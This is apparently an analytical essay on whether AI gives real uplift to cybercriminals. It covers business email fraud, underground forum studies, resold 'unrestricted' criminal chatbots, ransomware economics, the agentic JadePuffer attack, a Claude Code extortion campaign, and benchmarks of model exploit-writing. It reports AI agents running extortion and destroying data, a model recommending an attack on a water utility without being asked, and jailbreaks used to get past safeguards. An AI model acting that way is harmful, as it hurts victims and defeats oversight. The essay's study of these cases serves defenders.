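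Cheaper writing matters less for large business email frauds than for mass phishing. The average complaint in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000. If a criminal kept half of that, and each attempt took 34 minutes of research and writing and cost $3.10, one success in about 20,000 attempts would cover the cost. The work of tailoring an email can't have been what kept criminals away from victims like these. AI could still help by making the request more convincing, or by letting a gang pursue smaller companies where the likely gain is a few hundred dollars.

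Complaints to the FBI don't show a dramatic effect from AI so far. Reported losses from business email fraud were 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while losses from all crimes reported to the FBI rose by 67%. Complaints about business email fraud grew by 15% over the same two years, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. More attacks on smaller victims would produce this pattern, but so would banks freezing transfers faster or more small companies reporting fraud.

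## What criminals on underground forums do with AI

Underground forums, where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice, offer evidence of AI use from the attacker's side, while complaints to the FBI and phishing trials cover the victim's. Some forums are open to anyone, while others admit only people whom existing members invite or vet. Beginners use forums to learn, which makes forums a good place to look for signs that AI has made it easier to carry out attacks that are limited by skill.

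### What a beginner could already buy

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces cybercrime-as-a-service back to customer support. Early criminal tools were hard to use, so buyers also paid for help setting them up. As the tools improved, developers found they earned more by selling access and support together as a service. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2020) lists services that less-skilled users could buy before chatbots, including cash-out, botnet management, ransomware configuration and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Beginners could also copy scripts that had become less effective and that sellers now gave away. A chatbot that writes attack code therefore gives a beginner uplift only if its code is better than existing code that other people have tested.

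### Six stages in the growth of a criminal business

Anderson and colleagues treat a cybercrime as a start-up that passes through six stages. The right-hand column below shows these stages for search-engine spam, in which people fill websites with cheap text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from the adverts.

| Stage | Meaning | Search-engine spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Conditions that make the crime possible | Search engines send visitors to websites, and advertisers pay to reach them |
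| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources a newcomer needs | Low, because ready-made website templates are easy to get |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first experiments | Publishing many more pages |
| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows that growth | Writing the pages and getting them to rank |
| Defenders | Opponents who are absent or ineffective | Search engines demote poor pages, but not all of them |
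| Saturation | Hard limits, such as competition for the same resources | More pages compete for the same searches |

AI can remove the writing bottleneck here, but it does nothing to increase the number of searches.

Criminals also lack outside investors. The researchers' own summary of the framework (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2021) compares a cybercrime gang to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang has to pay for new products out of its profits, so it is more likely to adapt technology that legitimate companies have developed than to build its own.

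### Reading the threads

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups similar texts, to sort the threads into 122 topics, and chose 11 on AI for closer study. This method shows how interest in a subject rises and falls, but on six boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of threads in any topic.

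The researchers also read 3,203 threads themselves. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", programming by telling a model in plain language what the software should do. One researcher then read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing copies of the forums, to understand the community as an ethnographer would.

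In the threads the model picked, criminals seemed to use AI mainly for programming, but the random threads showed that other uses were far more common. Because the model chose four-fifths of the threads, the share that mention a given use is a poor measure of how common it is.

### Beginners and experienced coders

Until the end of 2025, beginners found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts. Forum users explained that someone who can't program doesn't know which part of the code has failed or how to ask for a fix. Experienced members often mocked those who posted their attempts to build attack tools with AI. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

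Many beginners value belonging to a group of hackers as much as what they learn from it, so a chatbot that answers their technical questions only partly replaces the group.

People who could already program saved time by using chatbots instead of looking up error messages or consulting cheat sheets. They mostly worked on ordinary software, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. They lost some of the saved time checking the chatbots' output, and a few worried that their own skills were fading.

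The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026, which raised the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The number of new threads per month was about four times higher than before, although changes in the archive's coverage may explain part of the rise. From January 2026, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore no longer fits the data on adoption.

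Newcomers to underground forums still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools. Others said they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Many reported falling prices for software work, and some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. If writing software had been the main obstacle, more of them should have been earning money once they had it.

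### Search spam, bots and falling profit per unit

AI was most useful in businesses that already depended on volume. Search spammers used models to fill their websites with text, but from 2024 many of them reported falling income. They blamed people who asked chatbots instead of searching, and the AI summaries Google had started placing above its results. They responded by publishing even more pages to make up for earning less from each one. This still took a lot of human work, because Google ranked pages lower if they looked mass-produced.

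A simple model shows why cheaper writing need not make spammers richer. Suppose they compete for a fixed monthly pool of advertising money, R. Each page costs c per month to produce and maintain, and N pages share the pool equally. Each page then earns R/N, and spammers keep adding pages until this falls to c, so:

N = R/c

If the pool is $1 million and a page costs $1, spammers break even at a million pages. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, they break even at ten million pages, but their total income is still $1 million. A spammer who keeps writing pages the old way now loses 90 cents on each. If Google's summaries also halve the pool, the break-even point falls to five million pages and total income to $500,000.

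In this example, AI greatly increases the volume of spam, and spammers end up with less money. The main harm is to people who have to search through more rubbish. The model fits the forum posts fairly well, although real spammers differ in skill, so the best ones can still make a profit. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding had likewise become a basic requirement for everyone and brought no extra profit.

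Other schemes had similarly small returns. People used chatbots to write e-books for sale, a business that often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some tried to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting mentions on sites such as Reddit. Social media bot operators used AI to make their accounts seem more human, but still had to manage them carefully to avoid bans. Talk of phone farms increased notably in 2026, which suggests that bot operators needed more hardware as well as more text.

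Saturation can also make human labour more valuable. In what the forums call "eWhoring", a scammer sells sexual chat or images while pretending to be someone else. Sellers reported that some customers had switched to AI companions and that others had become suspicious of automated replies. Some sellers responded by offering more personal conversations at higher prices. In this trade, chatbots seem to have shrunk the pool of people who fall for scams, although Schneier and Raghavan had expected them to enlarge it.

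### The two scenarios

The more extreme of the two possible futures in the study's title is the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this future, criminals can buy a "gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal group with little supervision. Even then, saturation would limit the owners of these systems, because they would compete for the same hijacked computers, servers and customers.

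In the milder case, "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and simple automation, but their businesses work much as before. Because the work takes less skill, newcomers join and sell poor products built on code they don't understand.

Hughes and colleagues found elements of both scenarios. Coding assistants have become ordinary tools, as in the second, and the contest between bot operators and the large platforms slightly resembles the first. But AI had not clearly lowered the skill beginners needed, so on that point the evidence falls short of even the milder scenario. The researchers also found almost no discussion of agents that could run servers, manage botnets or handle cash-out.

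### A smaller study of more exclusive forums

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is based on 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some of which admit only invited or vetted members. Flare, a security company that employs Paquette, supplied the data. Its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads, and the researchers selected the relevant ones by hand, leaving out threads on subjects such as AI pornography and automated cryptocurrency trading.

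The results mostly agree with the Cambridge study. Forum users talked more about misusing mainstream products than about anything else, and ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads on legal tools. They thought AI was more promising for scams than for malware. Users expressed concerns in about 18% of the coded passages, most often doubts about whether AI was useful. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity.

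Sundriyal and colleagues found the same preference for mainstream products on Dread. Their search returned 968 matches for general-purpose models and 109 for models aimed at criminals. In Dread's hacking community, posts about AI drew no more comments than other posts, so the subject was apparently no longer a novelty there.

But the exclusive forums also contained more ambitious projects. In about a third of the threads Dupont and colleagues studied, participants seemed able to design and build AI systems themselves. Members of one elite forum, Exploit.in, asked for a section on AI in March 2025 and got it. One seller advertised a system that would telephone victims in several languages, and other users discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims. An advert doesn't show that a product works, but these examples suggest that automation may reach professional groups well before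 it appears on open forums.

### What criminal AI services sell

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as unrestricted models for criminals. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a report on their study, says many resold access to mainstream models. The services were often short-lived, and buyers argued about their quality or feared the sellers were recording what they typed. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found 212 services that depended on only eight back-end systems.

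One much-publicised service soon closed. Its self-described developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that others could get the same or better results from ChatGPT. Forum users asked for free access to such services far more often than they described using them successfully.

The best recent evidence is the leaked source code of one service sold as "hacker AI". Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports the investigation, by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The code showed that the service was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions. It summarised public articles on cybersecurity, and the more advanced features in its adverts did not exist. Sellers of "hacker AI" were charging between $60 and $700,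 while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives $20–50 as the price of an ordinary subscription.

More than 4,000 people had registered with the leaked service, but only about 200 had paid. If each paid once, at a price within the market's range, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000. That may have been a decent return for relabelling a free model, but the revenue is better evidence of what beginners will pay for than of what they can do with it.

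Bad products are easy to sell because buyers can't easily judge them in advance or get their money back. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) asks how criminals who distrust each other intensely managed to build a specialised industry. AI sellers have not yet solved this problem of distrust. From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw more scams in which sellers took money for access to Claude that they didn't have.

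Real accounts with mainstream providers are probably worth more to a capable criminal than models built for crime. In June 2025, one seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI-as-a-service* that the criminal AI trade is shifting effort from building models to sharing tools, prompts and access.

### Safeguards as a cost

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had increasing difficulty getting mainstream models to ignore their restrictions after late 2024, a result they call possibly counter-intuitive. Early users had often succeeded, but later a method that worked usually lasted only days. A determined attacker could keep looking for new methods, but someone trying to run an automated business needs one that will still work the following week.

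Prices give some indication of how much safeguards hinder criminals. In 2023, one group was selling fake nude images of real people for about $1 each. If every image generator had produced them on request, few customers would have paid. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, though a falling price could reflect more competition between sellers rather than weaker safeguards.

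Safeguards have little effect on requests for spam articles, marketing text or ordinary programming, because these requests look legitimate. Safeguards may also matter less as open models improve. In 2025, forum users considered the models they could run on their own computers much slower and weaker than commercial ones. Kommersant reported that by December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University judged open models comparable to closed systems on cyber tasks.

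### What silence can prove

The Cambridge study covers open forums, so it misses closed gangs, government hackers and people who work alone. Successful criminals also have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Some people who do post may be undercover analysts, as Dupont and colleagues note about their own sample.

Forum posts also overrepresent AI's failures, because beginners are more likely to ask for help when a chatbot's code doesn't work. If AI replaced forums as a source of advice, the remaining posts would make it look less useful than it was.

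Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were producing large gains, some criminals would be selling the method, since they already make money by selling each other tools and tutorials for other profitable methods. This argument is good for open forums, where sellers want publicity, but weaker for a small group that earns more by using a tool than by selling it.

The study's findings also show that a lack of discussion is hard to interpret, because a decline in posts can't by itself show whether a method succeeded or failed. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the method had matured and worked well. They take the near-absence of threads about agents as a sign that few people use them. Both readings are reasonable, since the article writers first shared tips for a time and the agent users have not.

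### Evidence from late 2026

The sample ends in July 2026, before the newest agents, and some later reports point to faster change. The security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). It also found that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%, though the amount may still be small in absolute terms. The tool is an exception to the Cambridge finding that nobody was selling this kind of automation. Its users don't pay for the computing, so falling AI prices would help them less than they would help honest customers, but they need a steady supply of stolen keys.

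Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, reports a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). The number of products is weak evidence of capability because, as the leaked Russian service shows, many may be the same model under different names.

In at least one case, AI seems to have supplied expertise that an attacker lacked. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who used Claude in early 2026 while looking for targets in Monterrey, Mexico. Without being asked, the model found a water utility's control interface and recommended attacking it, but the attack failed. The attacker may have had other skills, so this is better evidence that AI can widen a hacker's range than that it can replace training altogether.

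Criminals seem to expect AI to reduce demand for their labour. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found this fear on underground forums. This fear is consistent with the falling prices for software work in the Cambridge data. Hughes and colleagues worry more about the legitimate job market, because layoffs there could push skilled developers into crime. That would increase the supply of capable criminals even if beginners learned nothing from AI.

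A service that appeared in November may matter more than any of the criminal chatbots. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims’ profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a catalogue of infected computers, each with a description of its apparent owner, workplace and potentially valuable data. Buyers can search it in ordinary language, for instance for a computer at a clinic's reception desk. Herley doubted that scammers could learn to pick out viable targets, but this service offers to do this for them. The security company Hudson Rock found several of the advertised records in its own database, so the stolen data is probably genuine. It is still unknown whether the descriptions are accurate enough to earn buyers more money.

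## Ransomware and data extortion

Criminals who buy access to other people's computers often want it for extortion. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. In data extortion, the attacker copies the files and threatens to publish them. Many gangs do both. Beginners are limited by skill, because they have to take over a company's network without being noticed. But the attacker's earnings depend heavily on the victim. A company with good backups can restore its files without the key, and one that doesn't trust the gang to keep the files private has little reason to pay.

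### From access to payment

Some attackers get in themselves, using stolen passwords, unpatched software or a phone call to the help desk. Others pay an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the access. The average price of access was about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. SANS, a security training organisation, puts the average at about $671 for 2025. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers, less than 2% of the $820 million it traced to ransoms in 2025. It probably misses many brokers' accounts, but access still looks like a small expense.

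Access to a well-defended company can cost far more than the average broker's price. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access through his work computer. 15% of a $1 million ransom would be $150,000, about 340 times the average broker's price.

Once inside, the attacker takes over more machines, looks for valuable data, and then copies it, encrypts it or both. Many attackers are affiliates who use software that a separate group develops and maintains, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. Coveware, a Veeam-owned firm that negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that affiliates take the larger share of the ransom. According to Check Point Research's *Behind the Curtains of the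 Ransomware Economy*, the opening demand and the negotiation depend on factors including the victim's finances and insurance, the quality of the stolen data and the gang's reputation.

Ransomware and data extortion used to be extremely profitable. Coveware's *Law enforcement doxxing raises risk profile for threat actors* (2024) cites an earlier analysis in which profit margins could approach or exceed 90%. At a 90% margin, an AI that did all the work for free would raise the profit on each attack by only a ninth. Costs have risen since then, because gangs now pay for data storage, harassing phone calls and websites that can stay online despite complaints. Even so, a successful attack has little cost to cut, so most of the possible uplift has to come from more attacks or larger payments.

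### What victims pay

Coveware publishes quarterly figures from its own cases. The figures below include those in Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The payments for the end of 2025 are calculated from the percentage changes that Coveware reported in the next quarter.

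| Quarter | Victims who paid | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 23% | $140,000 | $377,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 20% | about $323,000 | about $591,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 23% | $301,000 | $680,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,881,000 |
| July–September 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,000 |

Figures for ransom payments fluctuate because a few large cases dominate them. In the spring of 2026, the Silent Ransom group extracted large sums from law firms by threatening to publish clients' records. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT support, and some walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

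The payment rate has fallen for longer and more steadily. Veeam gives seven annual averages for Coveware's cases, which fall from 77% to 24% in 2025. Victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted are the least likely to pay, and only 15% did in the second quarter of 2026. They have good reason not to pay, because nobody can prove that a criminal has deleted every copy. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete.

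Other sources give different payment rates. In Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of organisations that had their data encrypted by attackers paid, close to the average of the past four years. Coveware says its rates are lower than those in surveys because of the help its clients get. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21% of the security company GuidePoint's clients paid in the third quarter of 2026 (about six of 29), compared with 50% a year earlier (nine of 18), so both samples are small. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, quotes Verizon's 2026 figure that 69% of victims refused to pay. A payment rate of 20% is therefore reasonable for companies with professional negotiators and probably too low for everyone else.

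FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, counted more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, peaking at about $1.1 billion in 2023. Chainalysis's worldwide total for 2025 was $820 million. Attacks rose 50% that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The 2025 total may still rise as Chainalysis identifies more payments, and there is no annual total for 2026 yet.

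The number of attacks is uncertain because most counts come from websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs have most reason to name those who refuse to pay. When a smaller share of victims pays, the count rises even if the number of attacks stays the same. In Coveware's cases, the share who refused rose from about 70% in 2024 to 76% in 2025, which would add roughly 9% more names and explain only part of a 50% rise in the count.

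### A run that cost 70 cents

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University in which a language model writes the malicious code during the attack. The program contains plain-English instructions instead of finished malicious code. The model examines the infected computer, picks out sensitive files, decides whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

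The researchers tested two open models on simulated personal, company and industrial computers. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code. The smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs where its code worked at all, and some of its errors could have left files unrecoverable. In a case study on a simulated company server, the larger model found and encrypted nine of ten sensitive files. It refused to extract personal information from them, so the ransom note was generic, but the rest of the attack went ahead.

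A complete run of the prototype used about 23,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. Raz and colleagues conclude that automation could make smaller victims profitable. But the prototype starts on a computer the attacker has already infected, and it doesn't gain extra privileges, spread to other machines or hide from security software. The researchers also did not model negotiation or payment.

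The cost of a successful extortion includes the failed attempts. Suppose an attacker buys access for $439 and spends 70 cents on each AI run, half of the purchases lead to a successful attack, and a fifth of the victims pay. Each payment then requires ten purchases, costing $4,390, and ten AI runs, costing $7. Free AI would save the attacker less than 0.2% of that total, and an even smaller share if human labour were counted. The 70-cent figure is good evidence that one part of the work has become cheap, but that part was never the main expense.

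### One operator and 17 organisations

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a campaign in which one criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data rather than encrypting it, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

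Besides writing code, the AI helped find vulnerable systems, collect passwords, move through networks and decide which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the demands. The human set the goals, directed the operation and was responsible for collecting the money. Using a commercial service was a mistake, at least in hindsight, because Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts.

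Anthropic reported the demands but no payments, so the attacker's income is unknown. Coveware reported that 19% of data theft victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, about three of the 17 victims would have paid, for a total of about $450,000 at that quarter's median payment of $140,000. The true figure could easily be zero, since three expected payments leave a lot of room for chance and victims may find an unknown extortionist less credible than an established gang.

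This is still stronger evidence of uplift than the laboratory prototype, because one person seems to have done work that would normally need several specialists, and did it against real defences. It isn't clear how much of this the person could have done without AI, or how many organisations resisted the same methods.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an AI agent attacked a company's database server and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", meaning extortion that a language model runs from end to end. Clark works for Sysdig, a cloud security company that sells protection against such attacks and gave the attacker the name JadePuffer.

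The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords and searched for other systems, then used administrator credentials to attack a separate server. Sysdig could not establish where those credentials came from. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on that server and deleted the originals, along with whole databases. Clark concludes that the attack was automated partly because of its speed. After one failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to find the likely cause and send a working fix. Its code also contained long explanations of what it was doing, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.

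The attack was incompetent as extortion because the agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The agent's claim to have backed up the deleted data is unverified. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. The address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins in total, but Sysdig could not tell whether the attacker controlled the wallet. Sysdig identified one extortion target and no payment.

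The human's role is disputed. In the view of Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, a person was still directing the model and looked unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). CyberScoop also notes that the agent did not carry out every step. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* lists negotiation among the tasks the agent automated, although Clark describes a ransom note and a contact address but no exchange between the agent and the victim.

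Clark concludes that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now carry out a ransomware attack. That is true of breaking into a neglected server and destroying its data. Most of the weaknesses involved were old and publicly known, and an agent can try thousands of them cheaply. But an unskilled operator who can't recognise a missing decryption key or a made-up payment address may do great damage without earning anything. This case therefore counts as a success when estimating harm, even though it appears to have failed to make money.

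### The smallest ransom worth pursuing

Whether automation makes small firms worth attacking depends on the smallest ransom that covers the cost of an attempt. Suppose an affiliate pays the 2026 average of $439 for access, and one purchase in ten leads to a payment, as in the earlier example. The affiliate gives 20% of the ransom to the software's developers and loses 15% of the rest in laundering, keeping 68%. Each attempt takes 20 hours of work at $30 an hour. These figures are invented, except for the access price and a payment rate close to Coveware's.

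In the profit equation, c is $1,039, p is 10% and G is 68% of the ransom. The affiliate breaks even when the average ransom is:

$1,039/(0.10 × 0.68) ≈ $15,300

The next table changes one thing at a time. In the last two rows, AI does nine-tenths of the work and costs $10 per attempt:

| Situation | Cost per attempt | Attempts that lead to payment | Break-even ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at its 2023 price, human labour | $2,000 | 10% | $29,400 |
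| Access at its 2026 price, human labour | $1,039 | 10% | $15,300 |
| AI does most of the work | $509 | 10% | $7,500 |
| Same, but half as many victims pay | $509 | 5% | $15,000 |

Automation can make smaller victims profitable. An affiliate who attacks a small firm that would pay $10,000 loses $359 per attempt on average without AI, but makes $171 with it. However, the fall in access prices lowered the threshold for a profitable target by nearly twice as much as AI did, and halving the share of victims who pay would cancel almost all of AI's effect.

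Even if labour were free, the threshold would be about $6,500 because attackers would still have to pay for access. An agent that breaks in by itself through old flaws, as JadePuffer did, could avoid that expense. If it succeeded as often as an affiliate with purchased access, the threshold would drop to about $1,000, making very small businesses viable targets. AI that finds new flaws could lower the price of access further.

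Even when a small firm is profitable to attack, a larger one may be a better target. Suppose a larger firm would pay $400,000, with the same odds, but access costs $5,000 and the attack takes 200 hours. Without AI, the affiliate makes about $81 per hour of work, on top of wages. If AI does nine-tenths of the work for $100, the affiliate makes $1,075 per remaining hour, compared with about $85 for the small firm. Affiliates with limited time would use AI on larger firms first, and move to small ones when they run out of good large targets or when an attack needs almost no supervision.

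### Victim sizes and attack counts in 2026

Coveware's cases don't show a move towards small firms. The median victim had 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025 and 750 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In the later quarter, firms with ten employees or fewer made up 5% of cases and those with 11 to 100 employees 18%. The share of cases involving companies with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% in a single quarter.

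Coveware's data are weak on the smallest victims, because a shop with six employees is unlikely to hire a professional negotiator. Chainalysis tracks payments from firms of any size, and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives its median for 2025 as $59,556, less than half of Coveware's lowest quarterly median since mid-2025. But the Chainalysis median rose from $12,738 in 2024, and a wave of small payments would have pushed it down. Small victims who refused to pay would not appear in it.

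By contrast, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever*, describes growing pressure on small and medium-sized businesses, though this is compatible with a stable share of victims if total attacks are rising. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, argues that smaller companies may suffer the heaviest losses because they can't afford or can't access the best AI for defence. In Sophos's survey, only 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000, which supports the idea that smaller companies are easier to attack.

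Ransomware attack counts reached record levels in the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks, GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 2,830. Growth earlier in the year was modest. *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (inside-it.ch, 2026) reports 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half, 6% more than a year before. If AI had already made most small firms profitable to attack, counts would probably have risen much more steeply, although gangs may not bother to name very small victims.

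If AI were letting individuals do the work of a gang, more attacks should come from people working alone or in tiny groups. The share of Coveware's cases in its "lone wolf" category rose from 6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 17% in the second quarter of 2026, but fell back to 6% in the next quarter. The high-volume strategy has also declined. In 2025 the Akira gang attacked companies of all sizes, asked for less and got paid more often than average. It accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of that year, but a year later it was no longer among the leading groups. Neither change is strong evidence about AI's effect, because gangs also break up after arrests and quarrels over money.

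The 2025 totals better fit the claim that victims limit revenue, since attacks rose by half while payments fell. But that limit isn't completely fixed. Chainalysis suggests that criminals may be getting larger payments by analysing stolen data and making more specific threats. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed, AI did that analysis. A model could search thousands of stolen documents for a company's insurance policy or the document it most wants to hide, cheaply enough to be worthwhile even for a fairly small victim.

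AI can't easily make a criminal's promise to restore data or keep it private more believable. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption because victims are more willing to pay for a decryption key than for a promise not to publish stolen data. Victims can test a key on a few files before paying. But if more attackers lose their keys as JadePuffer did, victims will have less reason to pay anyone they don't recognise, including attackers who could restore the data.

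## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Attackers often break into computers through vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let someone do things the owner doesn't allow. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix is available. Finding zero-days in well-defended products and writing exploits for them was the standard example of a skill-bound attack because so few people could do it.

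Prices reflected this scarcity. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Honest employers compete for similar people. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security specialists, although most of those jobs would not involve work this difficult.

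### From a flaw to money

An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit, use it against a real target and then earn something from the result. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Many flaws can only crash a program. An exploit may work on a test machine but not on a defended one, and a successful break-in may yield nothing that anyone will pay for.

Programmers had cheap ways to find flaws before language models. For more than a decade, they have used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing made some kinds of flaw much cheaper to find, but the prices brokers paid still rose as phones and browsers became harder to attack. Brokers pay for secret, reliable access to a current product, and turning a crash into that kind of access takes much more work.

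### From 22 Firefox flaws to 271

In 2025, models could find zero-days, but not reliably. Happe describes a researcher who ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system. In eight of the runs, the model found a previously unknown flaw.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 of these bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). People still did much of the checking. Anthropic's staff confirmed the first flaws by hand, and Mozilla then asked for the rest in bulk and sorted them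 itself.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting these flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and only two succeeded, an average of roughly $2,000 per working exploit. Both worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its defences removed.

That gap closed within weeks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with a new Anthropic model, which the company initially released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, then reported its results on two harder tests built largely by academics:

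| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in several hundred attempts on Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of a browser component (ExploitBench, 41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| Exploits within two hours (ExploitGym, 898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |

All three tests gave the model a known flaw, so they measure exploit-building alone. ExploitGym also switched off some defences. The Firefox row counts successful attempts, many of which probably used the same flaws. Even so, the change is too large to be a scoring artefact. Epoch AI, a research group that compared about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

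The model was better at finding flaws too. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's later count of 271 bugs that Mythos found and Mozilla fixed for Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of other serious flaws in other software, including every major operating system and browser. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic sent these experts the flaws it considered most serious, so the model's ratings of the rest may be less accurate.

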